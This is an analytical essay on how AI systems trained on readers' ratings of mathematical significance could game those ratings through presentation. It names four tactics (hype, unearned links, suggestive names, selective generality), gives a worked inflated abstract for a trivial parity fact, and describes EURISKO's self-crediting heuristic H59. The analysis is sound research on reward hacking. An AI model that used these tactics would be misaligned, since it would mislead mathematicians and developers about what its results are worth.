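# Overclaiming significance in AI-written mathematics as a form of reward hacking

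## How mathematical work is rated, and how a rating becomes a reward

Readers of a mathematics research paper judge whether its proofs are correct, meaning that every step follows from what came before, and how significant its theorems are, meaning how much they matter to mathematics if correct. A correct result can easily be insignificant. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a machine could list true statements without end, and almost none of them would be worth a mathematician's time.

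AI systems now find proofs and draft papers around them. A developer who wants the theorems to be significant needs a way to tell which ones are, and the obvious way is to ask readers. A system trained on readers' ratings may learn to raise them by changing the presentation without improving the mathematics. Presentation is everything in a write-up that can change while the theorem and proof stay the same, such as the wording, the title, the names of concepts, the stated connections to other work and the chosen level of generality. Overclaiming means presenting a result as more significant than its content supports, which a paper can do even if every sentence in it is true.

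### Who makes the two judgements

At a journal, the same referees usually check the proof and advise the editor on whether the theorem is significant enough to publish there. Prize committees mostly weigh significance, since other mathematicians have usually checked the proof by then. Checking is laborious, and referees do not always manage it. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) note in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* that gaps and occasional outright errors still get into print in the mathematics of control engineering.

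People also judge the significance of theorems outside journals. Gangloff studied these judgements in Mathlib, a large shared library of computer-checked mathematics. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file (3,205 of them), curators put theorems on lists of famous results, and the community gives some theorems names (1,684). For any two of these selections, only 3 to 10 percent of the theorems in at least one are in both. Similar features of the statement and proof predict all three selections, so the choices are not arbitrary, but there is no master list of significant theorems to check a rating against.

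When AI systems write the mathematics, the people who run them do much of the choosing of questions and results. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the constructions and proofs and drafted the text, while the human author chose the questions and selected among the results. An AI laboratory also selects among results when it decides what to announce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

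Language models increasingly choose which mathematical problems and results deserve attention. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) treat judging whether a problem is worth solving as a separate skill from solving it, and note that researchers already use language models to filter machine-made problems and conjectures at scale. Gangloff explains that generating mathematics has become easy, so selection becomes the bottleneck. The models' judgements do carry information. Gangloff gave one model only the statement of each theorem and asked it to rate how significant working mathematicians would find the theorem. Within a subfield, the model ranked a theorem that Mathlib's contributors had marked as a main result above an unmarked one in about 76 percent of pairs.

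### What formal verification certifies

Formal verification uses a computer to check that a proof is correct, after a person or an AI system has written it in a language such as Lean. A Lean user states hypotheses (say, that $\rho$ is a real number less than 1) and a goal (say, $0 < 1 - \rho$), then gives commands that transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. A small program called the kernel checks every inference. The method suits AI-written mathematics well because the user has to trust the kernel but doesn't have to trust the proof's author.

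Lean's check is stricter than most refereeing. Mejari and colleagues formalised a textbook lemma about recovering a noise signal from its filtered version. The textbook proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum without comment, but Lean requires a justification. In supplying one, they found that the lemma holds with probability one but fails for certain noise sequences, such as one that doubles with each step into the past.

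The kernel, though, certifies only the formal statement. People still have to compare that statement with the intended one. They also have to read the prose proof, because a valid Lean file does not show that the prose is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong argument for a true fact, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0$ whenever $x \geq -1$. The argument rested on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a correct proof, which compiled even though the original argument was wrong.

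Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one written estimate needs four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem assumes five, so the written claim is stronger than the one proved in Lean. They ask that the written proof go through ordinary peer review, but do not say that it is wrong.

A formal proof certificate does not establish that a result is significant. Mejari and colleagues suggest that reviewers use the effort saved on line-by-line checking to judge whether the result matters and whether the proof is insightful. Most of the presentation is also written after the check. In *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), an AI tool called AxiomProver proved the main theorem and verified it in Lean, given only a statement in ordinary language. The human authors then had to digest the code, reconstruct the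 ideas and write a narrative that brought out the key insights. Lean's kernel does not check the title they gave that narrative or what they compared the theorem to.

### From ratings to a reward

In reinforcement learning, each output a system produces receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. For correctness, the reward can come from a checker that gives 1 if the Lean proof compiles and 0 if it does not. No such checker exists for significance, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion.

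The usual procedure begins with people comparing pairs of outputs and recording which they prefer (or scoring outputs one at a time). Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, give the common form. The reward model $R$ assigns a number to each candidate answer $C$ to a question $Q$, and the probability that a rater prefers $C_a$ to $C_b$ is

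$$P(C_a \succ C_b \mid Q) = \sigma\big(R(Q, C_a) - R(Q, C_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Fitting means choosing $R$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The system then trains against $R$. It writes drafts, $R$ scores them, and training shifts the system towards whatever scored well. The reward model is useful because human feedback is expensive, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) explains, and the model can stand in for it at any scale. *Thinking Machines* also raises the idea of a model that scores proof attempts for structural coherence or elegance.

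The formula has no term for why a rater preferred one draft. If a grander title decided some of the comparisons, the fitted $R$ can be higher for drafts with grand titles as well as for drafts with good theorems.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, carried out the whole procedure using citations instead of raters. They studied research ideas in computer science, physics, mathematics and other fields, so the result does not directly concern proved theorems. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper in each pair. Training raised their 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the mathematics pairs from 79.9 to 89.7 percent. They then used the judge as the reward model for another system, which proposes follow-up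 ideas. For each prompt, the system writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair of ideas, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The judge is trained on titles and abstracts, and the idea-writing system ends its answers with a title and an abstract, so the reward depends on the text scientists use to present their work. The judge stayed accurate on papers from after its training period, so it has learned something about which work gets cited. But highly cited papers may also have better-written abstracts, and labels that record only which paper won can't show whether the judge is recognizing better work or better writing.

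A developer can skip the fitting and use an LLM judge's score directly as the reward. An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade another model's output. In the version that Son and colleagues describe, it writes a short critique and then a score from 1 to 10. The developer can also skip training, and instead generate ten drafts, score them all and keep the top one. If the drafts are introductions to the same theorem and the judge scores the boldest highest, readers get the boldest introduction, even though the model that wrote it hasn't changed. A person who picks a favourite draft applies the same kind of selection pressure, but over fewer drafts.

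Such scores can be unreliable even when there is a right answer. Son and colleagues tested judges on research-level problems with nine AI-written solutions each, four of them correct. Four LLM judges ranked a correct solution first on 61 to 72 percent of problems. Two reward models specialised for mathematics did so on 37 and 8 percent, which is worse than picking at random. Judgments of significance can't be tested this way because there is no answer key.

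### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without achieving what the measure stood for. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on AI safety by Kumar and Garrabrant, uses the classic human example of teaching to the test. An exam score reflects a student's knowledge if the student learned the material, but if the student only drilled past papers, it reflects skill at exams, and the higher it gets, the less it shows about knowledge.

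A reward for correctness leaves some room for this. A system that earned a point for every proof that compiled could turn out trivial theorems all day. But the person who sets the task can close that gap by fixing the statement in advance. A reward for significance is harder to protect, because the measure is a reader's reaction to a text and the system writes the text. Four tactics could raise the rating without adding any mathematics:

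- Promotional language, or hype, praises the work with words such as "novel", "fundamental" or "unprecedented" and adds nothing that a reader could check.
- An unearned link is a stated connection to a famous problem that may be true but gives no progress on that problem.
- A suggestive name for a concept, theorem or system implies more than its definition delivers.
- Selective generality means stating a result at whatever level of generality looks most impressive, when the added breadth costs nothing or covers nothing new.

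### Systems that know only mathematics

Some AI safety researchers have wanted to build systems that learn nothing about people, and mathematics is the natural place to try. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls one version "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and inspect its internals to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything else. A model that has learned nothing about human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. Hubinger cautions that the most capable of these systems might still have goals at odds with ours, that a model confined to abstract problems could create other models without that limit, and that a system that never reasons about people could not help align later AI systems with them.

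Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the underlying argument with an AI that designs a city's transit system. The design looks good to the people who inspect it. Their approval is decent evidence that the design is good if the AI has information about transit but none about its inspectors. If the AI also has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to that model, so their approval is weaker evidence. More generally, outputs that look good are more likely to be good when the AI's information is about the subject than when it is about what looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as a loss of independent audit, because the inspectors' judgement no longer comes from outside the process that produced the design.

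They name theorem proving as an example of a task that does not depend on humans, which is true as long as the reward comes from a proof checker. They also count a machine-learning model of human yes/no approval as a human model, and a reward model fitted to mathematicians' ratings is similar. With such a reward, a system that had read nothing about human psychology would still receive information, draft by draft, about what impresses mathematicians. Training would have shaped its theorems to win admiration before any mathematician came to admire them.

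The contrast is one of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them. They also note that rejecting bad outputs and rebuilding the system pushes it towards outputs that fool the people judging them, though they expect this pressure to be weaker than pressure inside training. By that reasoning, a mathematics-only system would keep more of its safety advantage if mathematicians chose among its finished theorems than if their approval were the training reward.

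A system trained without mathematicians' approval still needs something to steer it towards theorems that people want, and Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the main difficulties of avoiding human models. The proposal is also far from current practice. The agents behind *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* ran on general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which learned from enormous amounts of human writing and so already contain a good deal of information about readers. A reward based on mathematicians' approval adds comparatively little to that information, but it does encourage the models to use it.

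## The view that ratings of significance will be gamed

The argument that AI systems will raise their ratings through presentation is easiest to follow with a formula for the rating $r$ of a draft:

$$r = c\,(s + b).$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the proof checks and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the true significance of the result, and $b$ is the part of the rating that comes from presentation. (The zero of the scale sits low enough that a checked result outscores a failed one.)

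A draft whose proof fails scores zero however well it reads, so training soon discourages such drafts. Among the drafts that pass, $c$ is always 1, so the model can score higher only by finding a more significant result or by presenting the same result more impressively.

### Why presentation is usually cheaper

A system has to find and prove a better theorem to raise $s$, and it may fail. It may only need to change the title or one sentence to raise $b$, and the proof will still pass the check. The check therefore adds risk to trying for a better theorem but not to changing the wording.

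For example, suppose a system has proved a result with $s = 1$ and $b = 1$, for a rating of 2. A harder theorem would have $s = 3$ and the same $b$, for a rating of 4, but the system can prove theorems that hard only 40 percent of the time. If it tries and uses the old result when it fails, its average rating is $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.8$. If it instead gives the old result a grander title that adds 1 to $b$, its rating is 3 every time.

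Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, when its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that if the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the developer would want. Some dimensions can require more effort than others, and their example is that factual accuracy takes more effort than formatting. Their work builds on that of the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

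The theorem gives the direction of the shift but not its size, which depends on how much effort each kind of improvement takes and on how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose, as a rough example, that results grow with the square root of effort, and that the same effort raises the rating three times as much when it goes into presentation as when it goes into significance. The system then maximises its rating by putting 90 percent of its effort into presentation, and significance ends up at about a third of what it would be if all the effort went into it. These figures are again an illustration, since nobody has measured how much effort either kind of improvement takes in mathematics. The theorem assumes that the evaluation misses something the developer cares about, so it would not apply to a rating that tracked significance perfectly.

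### One trivial fact, dressed up

The sum of two odd numbers is even, because $(2m+1) + (2n+1) = 2(m+n+1)$. To make this fact look significant, a writer could use all four tactics that raise a rating without adding mathematics.

The easiest way to game a rating of significance is to use promotional language. For example, a writer can call a fact about odd and even numbers "fundamental". That is hard to dispute, since a lot of arithmetic does depend on which numbers are odd and which are even, but it gives a reader no specific claim to check.

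The fact that the sum of two odd numbers is even could be given an unearned link to Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Every prime except 2 is odd, so the fact applies to nearly all the sums in the conjecture. But it doesn't help prove the conjecture, because it shows only that adding two odd primes produces an even number, not that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes.

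The next step is a suggestive name, the "parity rigidity principle". Mathematicians use "rigidity" for theorems, some of them very deep, in which a little information about an object determines the rest of it. The name is just about defensible here, because whether two numbers are each odd or even determines whether their sum is odd or even. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, an early paper on programs that invent mathematical concepts, Lenat (1983) noted that names have "great psychological import" even when the definitions behind them are equivalent.

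The last tactic is selective generality. A group is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two elements, such as the integers with addition. A subgroup has index 2 if it makes up half of the group, as the even numbers make up half of the integers. The general statement is that the product of two elements outside such a subgroup lies inside it. To prove this, let $H$ be the subgroup and take $x$ and $y$ outside it. Then $x^{-1}$ is outside $H$ too, and because there are only two halves, every element outside $H$ has the form $x^{-1}h$ with $h$ in $H$. So $y = x^{-1}h$ for some such $h$, which gives $xy = h$, an element of $H$.

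An abstract could now read:

> We prove the parity rigidity principle, a fundamental property of groups with a subgroup of index 2: the product of any two elements outside the subgroup lies inside it. For the integers, the principle determines the parity of every sum of two odd primes, the sums at the heart of Goldbach's conjecture.

The mathematical claims in this abstract are all true, Lean could certify the theorem, and a referee checking for false sentences would find none. In the formula, $c$ is still 1 and $s$ is still close to zero, so any extra rating comes from $b$.

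The general version covers new cases, such as the fact that two reflections of a regular polygon combine to give a rotation. But algebra students prove the general version as an exercise, so the extra breadth took the writer no effort. Selective generality is still hard to forbid, because mathematicians often have good reasons to state a result in its general form.

No mathematician would fall for this abstract, because the result is obviously trivial. The tactics are more likely to work for a technical result in a narrow field, where a reader from a neighbouring field might need days to see how little it adds and until then can judge it only by its presentation. It would take experiments to find out how much such wording changes real readers' ratings.

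### Choosing the best of sixteen drafts

When a developer skips training and keeps the best-rated of several drafts, a simple model shows how much of the gain in ratings comes from presentation. The model uses illustrative numbers, not measured ratings.

Suppose a system writes 16 drafts, all with correct proofs. Across drafts, $s$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1. Their sum, the rating, then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

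The chance that all 16 values drawn from a standard normal distribution fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{16}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one of them does. This formula gives an average maximum of about 1.77, so the best-rated draft scores about $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$ points above the average draft. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) uses the same formula to study researchers who try many statistical analyses and report the largest estimate.

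To find how much of that is significance, one can use a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for a measure that equals the true goal plus independent noise. When both parts are normal, they share the gain in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations):

$$\text{rise in } s = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(b)} \times \text{rise in } r.$$

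With equal variances, half of the gain in the rating, or 1.25, is in significance. If the standard deviation of $s$ falls to 0.5 while that of $b$ stays at 1, the rating rises by about 1.97, and only a fifth of that, or about 0.39, is in significance.

| Standard deviation of $s$ (that of $b$ is 1) | Rise in rating | Part from significance | Part from presentation | Rise in significance if the chooser could see $s$ directly |
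|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| 0 (sixteen write-ups of one theorem) | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |

In the first two rows, choosing by rating is still better than choosing at random, because it raises significance on average. But it raises the rating by more, so anyone who takes the rating at face value will overestimate the result's significance. The overestimate grows as the drafts become more alike in significance. They could easily be alike when one system makes sixteen attempts at the same kind of problem, since the theorems it can prove may be of similar value while the wording can vary freely.

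More drafts don't change the ratio of the rise in significance to the rise in the rating. With 1,000 drafts and equal standard deviations, the rating rises by about 4.58 and significance by 2.29, which is still half.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that $s$ and $b$ are independent, so better theorems are no more likely than worse ones to have grand write-ups. If better theorems tended to have grander write-ups, a high rating would be stronger evidence of significance. With a correlation of 0.5 between $s$ and $b$, the rise in significance in the first row would be 1.53 instead of 1.25. If a system tended to use grander wording for weaker results, and the correlation were $-0.5$, the rise would be 0.88.

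The calculation also assumes that the drafts are independent, whereas drafts from one model usually resemble each other. Biau shows that qualities shared by all the candidates cannot contribute to the gain from choosing among them. If each pair of drafts had a correlation of 0.5 in both significance and presentation, the first row's gains would shrink from 2.50 to 1.77 in rating and from 1.25 to 0.88 in significance. Presentation would still account for half of the gain in rating.

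A second reader sees the same title and the same claims about Goldbach's conjecture, so to the extent that readers react alike, the presentation effect carries over and a second rating doesn't correct the overestimate. It would if $b$ were only the first reader's passing mood. In Biau's setting, fresh data does expose a lucky result, because the luck doesn't carry over to the new sample.

Agreement between separate searches is no safeguard either. In one of Biau's examples, the true value of a quantity was 0, but the result of searching through 2,981 unbiased estimates of it averaged about 0.35. When the search was repeated on new data, the results varied only a third as much as a single preplanned estimate would, even though two searches almost never led to the same analysis. By analogy, several laboratories could each announce their best-rated theorem, and the ratings could be similar but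 all too high.

The normal distribution also matters because it makes very large values of $b$ extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It finds only a weak version of this effect when the gap between the measure and the goal is normally distributed. When extreme gaps are more common, as under a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, and selecting too small a fraction of top candidates can do harm. Which case applies to mathematics depends on whether a few ways of presenting a result raise its rating enormously. A credible-sounding claim to have nearly settled a famous problem might do this, and a search through thousands of drafts would tend to find it.

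Gao and colleagues saw harm of this kind in experiments on assistant models, with simulated raters and no mathematics. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers to general instructions against the small models and scored the answers with the large one. As the optimisation got stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, they fitted the curve

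$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the choice has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Sixteen answers correspond to $d \approx 1.35$, and the 60,000 that they tried at most correspond to about 3.2.

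Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall, because with that kind of noise, as in the sixteen-draft model, a higher rating always means higher significance on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other distribution or mechanism must have been at work, so the sixteen-draft model may be too optimistic. But training the small models on more comparisons gave better results and less of this failure, so the amount of damage depends on the quality of the reward model.

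*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant, that a measure can fail under optimisation pressure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The sixteen-draft example contains only the regressional kind, in which the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The extremal kind is harder to foresee because the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Among ordinary papers, a stated connection to a famous problem may be a fair sign of significance, since authors have reputations to protect, but it could stop being one among drafts that a system has optimised for their ratings.

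### EURISKO and the heuristic that credited itself

An early discovery program, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, had a measure of worth that went wrong. Lenat began work on it in 1976, after his earlier program AM had found both unique factorisation into primes and Goldbach's conjecture but had no way to predict which would matter more. EURISKO searched for new concepts in several fields, including elementary mathematics, microchip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships.

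Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided the search. One was to take any interesting function of two inputs and study what happens when both inputs are the same, which turns addition into doubling. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could use heuristics to examine, change and create other heuristics.

Each entry in EURISKO, the program described by Lenat (1983), had a worth score between 0 and 1000. The score reflected how useful the entry had been to the program, including how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies had come from it and how many modifications of it had proved fruitful. For example, the score for the energy gun, a weapon, dropped from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and got little from them. Other things being equal, the program gave priority to heuristics with higher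 scores. In one case, it archived a heuristic whose score kept falling while the score of an improved version rose.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. When they watched it closely, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture with high worth appeared. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account, adds that the heuristic did nothing useful.

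Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

H59 resembles the predicted failure in that a high score was supposed to reflect valuable discoveries, but putting a name on a list was much easier than making a discovery. EURISKO generated many heuristics and gave a high score to one that happened to collect credit, so the heuristic need not have had a plan.

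But H59 gamed the credit inside the program rather than human readers. It didn't make any conjecture look more significant than it was, and the people who examined it soon realized what it was doing. Lenat's fix also wouldn't work for ratings by readers. A developer can put the records of credit where a system can't edit them, but readers who rate significance have to read what the system wrote.

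Lenat judged some of EURISKO's work himself. During the war-game runs, he went through the results every morning, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". His approval affected which heuristics survived, so a heuristic could in principle have gained by appealing to him, but he reports no case of this. He also designed EURISKO to make a good first impression on its users, for instance by acting more subservient towards mathematicians than towards AI researchers, because he needed outside experts to stay interested. He doesn't describe the program using this feature to raise a worth score.

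The war game also shows that the harm from exploiting a measure depends on whether the measure is the real goal. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people to the next lower power of 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes in the rules, with little application to real naval design. He didn't mind, because he wanted to win the tournament, and EURISKO's fleets won it in 1981 and 1982. A developer who wants significant theorems uses a high rating only as a stand-in for that goal, so a program that exploits a loophole in the rating doesn't produce what the developer wants.

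## Three views that oppose or limit the prediction

The formula $r = c\,(s + b)$ assumes that readers give credit for presentation and that this credit is separate from the significance of the result. A mathematician could dispute both assumptions. Expert readers may ignore presentation, in which case $b$ is close to zero. Or presentation may be part of the mathematics, in which case some of $b$ belongs in $s$. A sceptic could also accept the formula but doubt that any model has exploited it, because the exaggeration so far has come from people and companies with something to sell.

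### Expert readers discount the packaging

A theorem has a precise statement, which a specialist can read before anything else. Even the abstract about the "parity rigidity principle" includes a plain statement of its theorem, and an algebraist can judge the result's significance from that clause alone.

No mathematician seems to have made this argument in reply to worries about AI, but mathematicians' accounts of how they read support it. The topologist Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, wrote that in a field he knew, he concentrated on the thoughts between the lines. He would look over several paragraphs, recognise the idea behind them, and often feel that he could write out the details more easily than work out what was on the page. He compared this to plugging in a new toaster without reading the 16-page manual. A grand title has little influence on someone who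 reads this way.

Referees also have to form their own opinion. *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) advises them to be confident of their view of a paper's correctness and importance, to defend that view in detail, and to compare the paper with other recent work in the field. A referee who does this can't call a result important just because the author does.

Authors also have reputations to protect. Stoimenow (2012), in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, notes that referees in mathematics often know who the author is but remain anonymous themselves. Anyone who oversells a theorem does so under their own name, and a reader may well referee their next paper. Mathematicians were arguing about exaggeration long before AI. Thurston wrote his essay in reply to an article in which Jaffe and Quinn criticised speculative mathematics and used some of his work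 as an example. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, complained that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" in published research.

Reputation limits overclaiming less in models than in mathematicians. Suppose overselling a paper brings a gain $g$ now and, with probability $p$, a loss of credibility $L$ later. Overselling is then worthwhile only if $g > pL$. For a mathematician with a career ahead, $L$ can be large. In training, a reward model usually scores each draft independently of earlier ones, so $L$ is zero for the model being trained. The people who publish the draft have reputations, but this restrains the model only if they penalise overclaiming in its reward.

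Expert ratings would still help. In the example with sixteen drafts, suppose specialists cut the standard deviation of $b$ from 1 to 0.5 while the standard deviation of $s$ stays at 1. Choosing the best-rated draft then raises significance by about 1.58 instead of 1.25, and significance accounts for 80 percent of the gain in rating instead of half. But with sixteen write-ups of a single theorem, specialists would only halve the gain from presentation.

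If specialists dislike hype and give lower ratings to papers that use the word "fundamental", training will also teach the model to avoid the word. The model may still make the understated claim that its result "bears on" a famous conjecture, unless the specialists recognize that as overclaiming too.

### Readers outside their speciality, and readers without time

Thurston was describing how he read in fields he knew. He also wrote that mathematicians give up on understanding the basic concepts of even neighbouring subfields unless they learned them as graduate students. Phrases that insiders recognise as idioms often mislead everyone else. At a 1980 workshop, he found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts would need an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true.

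Stoimenow makes a similar point about the whole subject. No one is an expert in all of mathematics, and applying a theorem often takes different knowledge from following its proof, so readers depend on journals to have judged the work properly. Many of the people who decide which theorems matter are outsiders in this sense, including most members of a hiring or prize committee. Raters hired by a developer to grade theorems from every field would often be outsiders too.

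Even within their speciality, referees take shortcuts. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes a referee who has seen a type of argument before and so checks only the details that, in their experience, are most likely to cause trouble. This works best when a paper shows where its difficulties are. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) points out that human authors tend to leave signs of struggle around the hard steps, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that has clearly been rewritten several times. AI polishing can remove these signs, making routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao is concerned that such a text is hard to learn from, but losing these signs would also make it harder for a referee to judge how much of a result is new.

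The number of papers is also a problem. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), the arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before review, listed 47,127 mathematics entries in the first eight months of 2026. That was 33.5 percent more than a year earlier, though part of the rise reflects growth across the whole server. The total works out to about 194 entries a day, or six or seven for each of the 30 subfields. Thurston estimated that members of a subfield could understand a paper on a significant theorem in "a few hours or perhaps days". At that rate, a specialist could not keep up with every paper in one subfield.

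AI accounts for a growing share of these papers. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics submissions and found that the share whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.39 percent in March to 14.09 percent by 20 August. Some of this increase could come from more disclosure rather than more use. *Hostages* (2026) reports that some journals have temporarily stopped accepting submissions because of the increase in manuscripts.

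Readers who can't read everything choose papers mostly by title and abstract. Suppose specialists open 30 percent of papers with grand abstracts and 10 percent of papers with plain ones. Even if they judge every paper they open perfectly, a theorem with a grand abstract gets three times as many expert readers as an equally good theorem with a plain one. Some AI-written proofs get no expert reader at all. Tao reports that the Erdős problems database, a website that collects open problems, already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number, no human expert has volunteered to check the proof, and in several cases the submitters said they weren't qualified to check it themselves.

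Reviewers may also have a language model read the paper for them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a finding reported in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews at a major AI conference. The finding concerns machine learning, not mathematics, but *Hostages* already says that refereeing AI-written papers without AI is unfeasible. The argument from expertise would then depend on whether a model discounts packaging as a specialist does.

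The argument is convincing when applied to specialists who read in their own field and have time to read carefully. A developer who wants millions of ratings is unlikely to get many from such readers.

### A name or a definition can be the contribution

Several mathematicians have held that much of a theorem's value lies in its connections, its generality and the concepts it uses. A writer would exaggerate these same qualities to make a weak theorem look strong.

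In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy held that a serious theorem connects significant ideas. An idea is significant if it links in a natural and illuminating way to many others, and Hardy thought it needed both generality and depth. As an example of a fact without generality, he noted that 8712 ($4 \times 2178$) and 9801 ($9 \times 1089$) are the only four-digit numbers, apart from trivial cases, that are multiples of their reversals. The proof is a little tiresome, and neither it nor the statement extends to anything interesting.

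He found depth harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ones usually harder to grasp. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs no idea deeper than divisibility. Mathematicians needed much deeper ideas, from the theory of functions, to estimate how many primes lie below a large number.

A reader who rates a theorem higher for its wide connections is therefore making a reasonable judgment by Hardy's standard. But Hardy also wrote that a property common to too many objects can hardly be exciting, and that too much generality leads to insipidity.

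Poincaré (1908), in *The future of Mathematics*, went further and argued that a word can create value. He held that an isolated fact is worth nothing until someone sees that it belongs with others, and that a new word is often enough to show the relation. In this context he called mathematics "the art of giving the same name to different things", meaning that when different objects share a structure, a common name lets a proof about one apply to all. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, warns that the line can sound like a complaint about confusing terminology.

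Poincaré's example was "uniformity of convergence". Suppose every function in a sequence is continuous, and at each point $x$ the values $f_n(x)$ approach a limit $f(x)$. The limit can still have a jump. Between 0 and 1, $x^n$ approaches 0 for every $x$ below 1 but stays at 1 when $x = 1$. Convergence is uniform if, for any margin of error, all the functions from some stage on are within that margin of the limit at every point at once. The limit must then be continuous. Poincaré recalled that once mathematicians had this term, they no longer had to repeat a class of long, similar arguments.

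Thurston cited "group" and "manifold" as names that make good handles for insights. Before the word "manifold" existed, an author might have needed a paragraph about coordinates and ten determinants, at least one of them nonzero. He wasn't sure that such names always gave experts new insight, but he thought they made insights much easier to communicate. That mattered to him because he measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helped people understand mathematics.

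Thurston's own career gave him a reason to care about exposition. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in what he called a "formidable mathematician's style". Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Thurston blamed his writing, which made the subject hard to enter, and the lack of credit left for anyone else, rather than a shortage of good questions. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to put his real thoughts into a set of notes, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the subject changed along with the style.

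David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, describes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) a theorem for which the definitions were nearly all of the work. The proof of this theorem, his second-best, took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. One of its definitions was also key when he settled a classical conjecture. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze on a similar experience with objects called diamonds. Scholze needed months, possibly a year, to find the name, and could only really start to think about the concept once he had it. The correct definition took another two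 or three years.

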